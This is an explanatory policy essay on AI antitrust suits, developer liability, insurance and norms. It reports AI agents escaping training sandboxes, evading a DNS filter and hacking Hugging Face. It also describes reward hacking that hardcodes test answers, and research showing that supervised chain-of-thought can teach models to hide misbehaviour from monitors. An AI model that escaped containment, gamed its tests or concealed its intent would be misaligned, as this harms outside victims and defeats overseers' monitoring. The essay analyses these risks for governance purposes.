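On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads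 of the other three laboratories endorsed it. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their argument rests largely on the order of events. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating,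 and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a laboratory that is unsure about the law will have a reason not to ask about it in public.

The alleged agreement may be hard to prove. A chief executive who endorses an essay hasn't promised to train less, and American courts don't treat parallel behaviour by rivals alone as an agreement. Lehane's statement is better evidence, but its value depends on what the companies discussed. Discussing flaws in sandboxes would probably be harmless, but discussing release dates could be illegal.

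Proving the injury may be harder still. OpenAI resumed training in October and Anthropic released improved models in November, so the plaintiffs must show that subscribers would otherwise have had something even better. Suppose they could show that six months of slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to 30 million people. The harm would be

30,000,000 × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $180 million.

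The plaintiffs are asking for treble damages, which would come to $540 million. Business customers, who aren't part of the proposed class, could claim far more. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $22 billion per six months. If customers lost 5% of that, their losses would be $1.1 billion, or $3.3 billion when trebled. Under American law, each company in an illegal agreement can also owe the whole sum, including the losses of its rivals' customers.

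The plaintiffs also asked the court for an injunction barring the companies from continuing the alleged agreement. They don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a rule that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

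SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its customers' claims to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration would have mattered because few people will individually pursue a claim worth a few dollars. In mid-November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The class was still only proposed at that point. The ruling was procedural, so it is poor evidence of whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

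### Whether the laboratories need an exemption

In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government only for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Amodei's waiver would have gone a little further and protected certain conversations. Such a waiver might let laboratories share information about dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't protect an agreement to train less. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

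Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat in this sense is a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Ferguson's suspicion matters because his agency helps enforce antitrust law. He has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

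A legal briefing on Mondaq quotes other current and former officials who say that existing law leaves room for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said "legitimate collaboration" on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and she thought those laws were sufficient to deal with dangerous or defective products.

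None of these remarks endorses a joint slowdown. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is true of many precautions. OpenAI, for example, can repair its own sandbox without asking Anthropic. But the remark doesn't address the case where safety requires a slower pace and rivals won't slow down.

The best argument for an exemption is that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the Justice Department doesn't object to an agreement. *Buist* began six days after Amodei's essay. Defending a pause could take years, so a laboratory's lawyers may advise against one that would probably survive in court.

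Companies have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition, and one antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes an antitrust exemption for this reason. Nearly all the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption written by Congress, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair an outdated statute. The same expert warned that if agencies let safety offset harm to competition, they might contradict the *Professional Engineers* ruling and encourage companies to plead other social goals. Another preferred to regulate AI directly because developers have shown that they lack the right incentives.

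The sceptics seem to be right that guidance would be enough for technical safety work. Existing law gives laboratories little protection if they agree to limit their pace, but that alone doesn't mean Congress should exempt them.

### Ways to cooperate, from safest to riskiest

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that laboratories have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The options below are ordered from safest to riskiest for a laboratory under the law as of late 2026.

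1. Independent decisions. A laboratory that limits its own RL, without any understanding with its rivals, has made no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply. Public offers to slow down if others do are less safe. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to stop competing on price.

2. Sharing technical safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that companies could generally exchange information on cyber threats, if they designed the exchange properly. The statement covered technical details and defensive measures but not prices, costs or business plans. If OpenAI told Anthropic how an agent had got past its DNS filter, that would be a close match. If it also told Anthropic when it planned to restart training, it would be sharing a business plan. Congress added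 an exemption for cyber threat information in 2015, but gave the statute an expiry date, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force.

3. Common technical standards. Laboratories could agree on how to count rollouts, record weight updates or test graders. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards and to many joint research ventures. If they notify the government, it can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. There is still a risk that large laboratories will write a standard that small ones can't afford to meet. A standard that fixed the maximum amount of RL would be a cap under another name.

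4. A Justice Department business review. Laboratories can describe a planned agreement to the department and ask whether it would sue. It may answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department later, and it doesn't stop private plaintiffs. Felstead suggests that laboratories had not tried this by late 2025 because a refusal to answer would have left them more exposed. Woodward's offer of a meeting may have reduced that fear.

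5. A statutory exemption. Once passed, an exemption could protect a laboratory much better than a business review, but a laboratory that acts before Congress does has no protection. The wording also matters. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity exemption, for exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". This would help with incident reports but might not cover a promise to train less. Felstead proposes changing the cooperative research act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

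6. A private pact on pace. Laboratories would agree among themselves to slow down, with no official approval. They could then face per se condemnation, treble damages and further suits by states and other customers.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might protect a joint slowdown without new legislation. It lets companies carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has initiated for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has used the section twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. For a slowdown to qualify, he would have to decide that slower AI training serves national defence, which seems unlikely while his administration resists calls for limits on AI.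 No published court decision has clarified how far the protection extends.

These protections would do different amounts for a joint cap on RL:

| Protection | Effect on a federal case | Effect on private suits | Would it cover a cap on RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy statement like that of 2014 | Shows how the agencies intend to act | Courts may find it persuasive | No, on the 2014 terms |
| Business review | States the Justice Department's present intention | None directly | Only if the department accepts it |
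| Cooperative research act | Guarantees the rule of reason | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages | Probably not |
| Section 708 | Gives the companies a defence | Gives the companies a defence | Possibly, if the President initiates it |
| A new exemption | Depends on its wording | Depends on its wording | Only if Congress includes limits on pace |

### Where a cap on RL compute belongs

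A reciprocal cap on RL compute is a private agreement on the pace of development, so it belongs at the risky end of the list. The laboratories could reasonably argue for the rule of reason, on the grounds that a cap limits only one input to a model and leaves them free to compete on price, service and better training methods. But the laboratories mainly compete on capability, and the cap is meant to slow its growth. The car makers in the European case also remained free to compete on almost everything else.

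It is hard to make a cap both effective and lawful. To be effective, the draft contract in the previous section needs signatories with 80% of the computing power for frontier training. The federal agencies' guidelines on collaboration, which they withdrew in December 2024, presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the participants held no more than 20% of the market. Computing power isn't the same as market share, but an agreement among nearly all the leading developers would far exceed that threshold.

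Signing separate contracts with the same auditor would reduce the legal risk a little, because no laboratory would see a rival's plans. But if each laboratory promises to stop when another's model fails, the contracts together still work like an agreement between rivals. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising a price agreement among five book publishers, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

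A drafter could lower the risk in several ways:

- The contract could take effect only after a favourable business review, and the laboratories could ask for the review before they settle the numbers.
- The auditor could tell every laboratory which environment or filter had failed, and each could decide for itself whether to stop its runs.
- The contract could drop the ban on using or releasing a model trained over the limit. That ban keeps a finished product from customers, so it looks even more like a restriction of output than the cap does.
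- The laboratories could replace the cap with a common quality test for graders. Customers benefit from better graders, and a laboratory that passed the test could do as much RL as it liked.

Most of these changes would also weaken the contract as a restraint. Without a promise to stop, a laboratory can't count on its rivals to stop too. The bond also has to be larger if the release ban is dropped. The safest choice is a cap that one laboratory adopts alone, but Gan estimates that this gives up most of the benefit of a common cap.

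Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop when its model crosses a set capability threshold. Developers would then stop to comply with the law and would need no agreement with one another.

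## Making developers pay for harm: liability and insurance

Liability law can restrain rival laboratories without any agreement between them, because each one pays for the harm its own models cause. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that this may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Liability also means the government does not have to choose a limit on RL, since a developer that pays for every escape can decide for itself whether to train less, test its graders harder or build a better sandbox. But this works only if developers expect to pay, and they often have little reason to expect that for harm done during training.

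### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose an agent in an RL run escapes its sandbox and wipes the booking records of a freight company that has never dealt with the developer. Restoring them costs $20 million. The developer hasn't sold the model or released it to anyone.

The freight company would probably sue for negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains the requirements in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The company must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care. It must also prove that this failure caused the damage, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it, and that the damage is of a kind the law compensates. The last requirement could be a problem because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about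 whether lost data is property.

Courts also take a narrow view of reasonable care. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, no judge asks whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. He expects that in AI cases, courts would similarly ask whether an available technique would have prevented the damage, but probably not whether the developer should have trained such a model at all.

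The choice of RL method could therefore count as carelessness, but the amount of RL probably couldn't. A well-known test from a 1947 case treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. If auditing the graders costs $100,000 and makes the $20 million accident one percentage point less likely, it saves

0.01 × $20,000,000 = $200,000,

so skipping the audit looks careless. To apply the same test to the amount of RL, a court would have to put a price on the capability the developer would have given up by training less. Judges usually avoid such questions.

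The freight company would also struggle to prove that the training method caused the damage. No published experiment separates the possible causes, so the developer's experts could say that a model trained with better graders might have escaped anyway. It would be much easier to blame the sandbox, because closing the gap in it would have kept the agent inside.

Developers' own statements could help a plaintiff who blames a model's training for harm. The law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the Hugging Face attack came from "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In its September guidelines, OpenAI also tells developers to clean their training tasks and penalise reward hacking. A plaintiff could cite those guidelines as evidence of what a careful laboratory does, even in a case against a different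 laboratory.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. It would fail here because the developer hasn't sold anything. Weil adds that courts have usually treated software as a service, and that the rule doesn't cover free models. The service classification is becoming less of an obstacle. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a federal court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead.

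If the developer later sold the model and it wiped another company's records, that company would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the damage. A different way of doing RL might count. The court would weigh the alternative's extra safety against its loss of performance, much as in a negligence case, but the company wouldn't have to show that anyone had been careless.

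A third doctrine, the fullest form of strict liability, covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These are uncommon and stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, so whoever does them pays for the damage, however careful they were. The freight company would only have to prove that the agent did the damage, and that the damage came from the kind of danger that makes such training abnormally risky. Weil thinks existing law could support the claim, but he doesn't expect courts to accept it soon, because judges will find it strange to treat some software development like blasting with explosives.

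Strict liability is the only one of these rules that gives developers a financial reason to do less RL. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule gives people a reason to be careful when they do something dangerous, but no reason to do it less often, since careful people pay nothing. If a laboratory with a good enough sandbox ran ten times as many rollouts, it would not expect to pay more under a negligence rule, but it could face ten times as many claims under strict liability.

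Under any of these rules, the developer couldn't defend itself in California by arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", because a state law has barred that defence since January 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The victim still has to prove the rest of its case.

### The lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

A victim may also choose not to sue. Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't take legal action, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law because its founder thought it important that "somebody do it", according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST knows of no AI agent that has hacked it. It says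 it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The anti-hacking law is an awkward fit. Dickinson Wright notes that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing.

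California has a stronger position because a state can sue without having been hacked. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

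The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counts one violation for each misled customer, the maximum for a million customers is $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

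Florida has requested the court order that comes closest to a limit on training. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they had hidden ChatGPT's dangers, including from children. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports his argument that the state has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not that waiting would do irreparable harm. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described him as seeking the order.

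An injunction of this kind could stop a training run before it did any damage, which a claim for compensation can't do. But it would bind only OpenAI, so rivals would keep training, and a judge in one Florida county would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

### Why ordinary damages deter too little

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

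0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion.

A developer with $200 billion to lose can't lose more than that, however large the judgment. Its own expected loss is

0.001 × $200 billion = $0.2 billion.

The developer therefore ignores $0.8 billion of the danger. It would save money by leaving out a $0.5 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though society as a whole would lose.

The less a developer owns, the more it ignores:

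| What the developer has to lose | Expected loss it counts | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $200 billion | $0.2 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion or more | $1 billion | 100% |

By this measure, the largest laboratories have become easier to deter through liability. Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion in November, so its shareholders could lose more than the full trillion. Victims couldn't collect that much, because the shares would collapse after a catastrophe, but deterrence depends on what the owners stand to lose. A laboratory could still limit that loss by putting its riskiest training in a subsidiary with few assets. And if the harm were well above the company's value, as in a catastrophe that kills most people, shareholders would still stand to lose far less than the harm done.

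The cap also weakens liability as a cure for racing. In the payoff table for two laboratories, a racer gained 5 and cost itself and its rival 3 each. If the courts made it pay a share *s* of the rival's loss, racing would stop paying only when

3 + 3s > 5,

so *s* would have to exceed two thirds. At 20%, the racer bears 3.6 and still comes out ahead.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Smaller accidents that a developer can pay for may come before a catastrophe that it can't. If an AI system does modest damage but could easily have done far more, Weil proposes that the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. Courts award punitive damages to punish or deter, on top of compensating victims for what they lost.

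The necessary award depends on how often small accidents reach court. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of an accident like the freight company's. To make the developer bear the missing $0.8 billion, the punitive award must be

$0.8 billion / 0.02 = $40 billion.

A developer with $200 billion could pay the award. The prospect of such awards would also affect training decisions, because a laboratory could lower its expected liability by running fewer or less dangerous rollouts.

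American constitutional law is the most immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. An award of $40 billion on a $20 million loss would be 2,000 times the compensation. At nine times, the freight company could get $180 million, and the developer's expected cost per run would rise by only $3.6 million. Weil's side can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

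Most states reserve punitive damages for malice, fraud or something close to recklessness. A developer that took ordinary care and still ran a large risk wouldn't owe them unless legislatures or courts relaxed this rule.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury believes an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the necessary award falls from $40 billion to $4 billion. Estimates in this field differ by far more than a factor of ten, and an error in either direction would be expensive. The freight company would also receive an enormous windfall unrelated to its own loss.

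Finally, small accidents may be too rare for the proposal to work. If they happened in only 0.1% of runs, as rarely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $800 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. With these numbers, the proposal works only if accidents that lead to a successful lawsuit are at least four times as common as catastrophes. The events of 2026 suggest that small accidents are common in cybersecurity. But a model that hid its intentions until it could do great damage would cause no small accidents first.

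Weil's answer to slow courts is partly legislation. He notes that judges can't announce a policy until a case reaches them, while safety depends on what developers expect. If AI advances quickly, developers may make the key decisions before the first case ends. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would hold a developer strictly liable when its system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and that no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen. That rule fits the freight company's case very well.

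### Comparing the proposals

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill on strict liability for frontier developers. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out its main clauses. A developer pays if its model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Victims don't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Each developer in a chain is liable for the whole sum, and they divide it among themselves afterwards. A developer that publishes a model's weights stays responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

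The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would not cover the example model from earlier sections, which used 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and RL together. It would not cover the freight company's loss either, which is a fiftieth of the property threshold. Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of the capped loss, since a developer that owes $1 trillion and has $200 billion pays only $200 billion.

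The bill also voids any contract that forces someone else to cover a frontier developer's liability. This clause responds to terms like those of one major provider, which Dickinson Wright says were updated to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it substantially and unforeseeably.

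*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that senators including Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for stricter accountability at a hearing on 30 September 2026, but that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley's prediction that companies facing liability would give "a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models".

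A day later he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers liable, under both civil and criminal law, if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. A laboratory training a model is both operator and developer, and the summary mentions no exception for models that nobody has sold. The bill would therefore help the freight company more than any other federal proposal here whose terms are clear. But "reasonable safeguards" is close to the negligence standard, so a laboratory with a good sandbox could still train as much as it liked.

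Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The freight company is such a third party. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described the Act as draft legislation on 7 October.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. Instead of "manufacturing", it refers to the "development or process used to produce" a system, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That process plainly includes RL. The act would also let a court infer in some cases that a design defect caused the harm, which would ease the hardest part of a case about training methods. It covers dangerous defects present when a developer deploys a system, so it probably wouldn't cover an accident during training. The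 act also matters for competition because foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits before deploying there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Another Senate proposal, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

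Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed the opposite incentive that year. The government would license private standards bodies, and developers they certified would be protected from claims over what users do with their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot" and points out that it encourages companies to be open about their practices. This is an important advantage because plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases rely heavily on what OpenAI disclosed, which gives other laboratories a reason to disclose less.

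The protection wouldn't apply to the freight company's case, because no user misused anything. A standards body could require limits on RL as a condition of certification, but a laboratory would accept them only if they cost less than the claims it expected to avoid, so the protection offers little incentive if those claims are small. In a separate draft statute, Ball favours a single national framework for developers over differing state rules on training, while preserving state common law, including negligence.

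| Proposal | What the victim must prove | Does it help the freight company? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | The model caused catastrophic harm | No, the loss is too small | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack | Yes | Announced 1 October 2026, not law by 9 November |
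| CLAIM Act | Less than under present law | Probably, depending on the final wording | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | A defect when the developer deployed the system | Probably not | Bill, not law by 9 November 2026 |
| Ball's certification scheme | The same as now, but a certified developer has a defence in misuse cases | Makes no difference | Private proposal, 2025 |

The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 and which applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help people injured by a finished model. But only individuals can claim, damage to property used solely for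 business isn't covered, and the developer must have put the product on the market or into service. The freight company's claim would fail on all three conditions. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI and negligence in 2025, so the freight company would have to rely on national law.

### When insurers can act as regulators

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when they often exploded. A company that wanted cover had to let the inspector in and fix what he found. An AI insurer could do the same with sandboxes and graders, but several things have to be true first:

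- The developer must expect to lose lawsuits, or a law must require it to buy cover.
- The insurer must be able to estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost.
- It must be able to see which developers are careful and charge them less.
- No single event may be large enough to bankrupt it.
- Rival insurers must not be able to win customers by asking fewer questions.

Accidents like the freight company's come close to meeting these conditions. The losses are limited, and an inspector could test a sandbox as OpenAI's red team did in September. The data are still poor, because OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control but not how many runs and evaluations they came from. An insurer could demand that number, which would make the count useful for setting a premium.

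Catastrophes are far from insurable. No record of past losses exists, one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and a $1 trillion loss would exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Aon, an insurance broker, put that capital at roughly $750 billion in 2025. An insurer would therefore limit what it pays, which recreates the problem of the capped loss. If a policy pays at most $5 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe has an expected cost to the insurer of $5 million. A 1% chance of a $1 billion accident has an expected cost of $10 million, so the insurer would care more about the accident.

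Insurers moved away from covering AI in late 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to do so at that time. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of $1 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, the newspaper reported, but a company that pays its own claims has no insurer to inspect it.

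In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling specialist policies, backed by Lloyd's of London, that insure businesses against their AI tools performing badly. These policies may lead a bank to choose a more reliable chatbot, but they don't give anyone a say in how a laboratory trains its next model.

If an insurer did cover training accidents and estimated a 5% chance of a $20 million claim during the example run, the expected claim would be $1 million and the premium perhaps $1.5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips for 75 days cost $72 million, so insurance would add about 2%. If a better sandbox cut the chance of a claim to 1%, the premium might fall to $0.3 million, and the $1.2 million saved could pay for some engineering. Halving the amount of RL would cut the premium by only about $0.75 million, a small sum next to the cost of the run. Insurance would therefore improve containment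 but hardly affect how much a laboratory trains.

Nuclear insurance shows one way to cover larger losses. American law requires operators to buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, all the operators have to contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. If five AI laboratories each had to contribute up to $20 billion after any one of them caused a disaster, each would have a strong reason to help make the other four's sandboxes safer, which is rare among rivals. But this arrangement would need a statute, and even the full $100 billion would cover only a tenth of the loss in the trillion-dollar example.

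### How far liability reaches the amount of RL

Delay and problems of proof reduce the developer's expected loss well below $0.2 billion. Suppose victims of the trillion-dollar catastrophe had a 30% chance of proving their case, and the developer would pay five years later. If it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the threat of liability is worth

0.001 × $200 billion × 0.3 / 1.1⁵ ≈ $37 million

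when it decides whether to start the run. The previous estimate of what a developer might gain from a six-week lead was $3 billion, about 80 times as much. If the developer had $2 trillion to lose, the threat would come to $186 million, still only a sixteenth of the gain. The 30% and the five years are guesses, but a developer would have to be much more worried about being sued than this before it trained less.

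Liability works better for smaller accidents, because the developer can afford to pay, the victim can point to a gap in the sandbox, and a safeguard often costs less than the claim. California's lawsuit and the Hawley–Murphy bill would probably make laboratories contain and monitor their training runs better. That would have prevented much of the harm of 2026, but a laboratory that did so could still go on scaling up.

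To affect scale, a law would have to make the developer bear the cost before the run. It could require the developer to deposit money against a possible catastrophe, in an amount that rises with the compute used. If tying up money costs 6% a year, the difference used earlier for the bond, depositing $200 billion for the 75 days of the example run would cost

$200 billion × 0.06 × 75 / 365 ≈ $2.5 billion.

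That is close to the $3 billion gain, so a developer would seriously consider a smaller run. But only a few companies could raise that much, so the requirement would protect them from new competitors. Someone would also have to set the amount required per unit of compute, which is nearly as hard as choosing a limit on RL, the decision that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

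## Professional norms and public pledges

A developer with no reason to fear a lawsuit may still care what its engineers, its customers and researchers at other laboratories think of it. Professional norms work through that concern, without requiring a court or a signed contract. A laboratory that follows a norm for its own reasons also hasn't made an agreement that competition law could forbid.

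### How a norm binds without a court

A norm restrains a laboratory if people in the field expect one another to follow it and can see when somebody doesn't, and if a laboratory that breaks it loses reputation, staff or customers. One example is publishing a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Readers can tell on the day of release whether the card is missing, and if it is, safety researchers will complain publicly and job candidates will hear about it.

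Restraint in RL is much harder to see. Laboratories keep the size of their runs secret, and a customer can't tell from a finished model how carefully the developer checked its graders. Suppose a breach would save a laboratory $100 million but cost it $1 billion in lost customers and recruits if it came out. By the reasoning used for the bond, the norm holds only if the chance of discovery is above

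$100 million / $1 billion = 10%.

People will certainly notice if a lab doesn't publish a system card, but they may not find out that it ran an extra month of RL. The parties to a contract can make up for poor detection by agreeing on a larger bond, but nobody can set in advance the size of the scandal that follows from breaking a public pledge.

Researchers have also never agreed on how much RL is too much, so an engineer who thinks a run is excessive has no standard to cite. They can more easily agree that a particular method is wrong, and have come close to doing so in one case.

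### The norm against grading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. The norm is that graders should not score this text during RL. Suppose a model working on the date function writes that the tests check only four dates, then returns those four answers. A grader that reads the reasoning could lower the score. Rollouts could then avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. RL would reinforce both, and the developer would lose the sentence that revealed the cheating.

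OpenAI found in 2025 that the written reasoning of AI models often includes explicit plans to misbehave, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that another model can flag these plans. It also found that strong supervision of the reasoning can train a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from competing laboratories and outside groups published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It explains why the reasoning a model writes out is informative. Today's models can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before they produce the next word, so on hard tasks they have to use the written text as working memory. On easier tasks they don't need to write out their reasoning but tend to do so anyway, and training can remove that habit.

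In their paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They don't ask for a ban on grading the reasoning, so the norm that developed around the paper is stricter than their recommendations. They list such grading among the dangers, but accept that a developer might reasonably trade a little readability for much better behaviour. They also warn that firm commitments could rule out useful safety methods.

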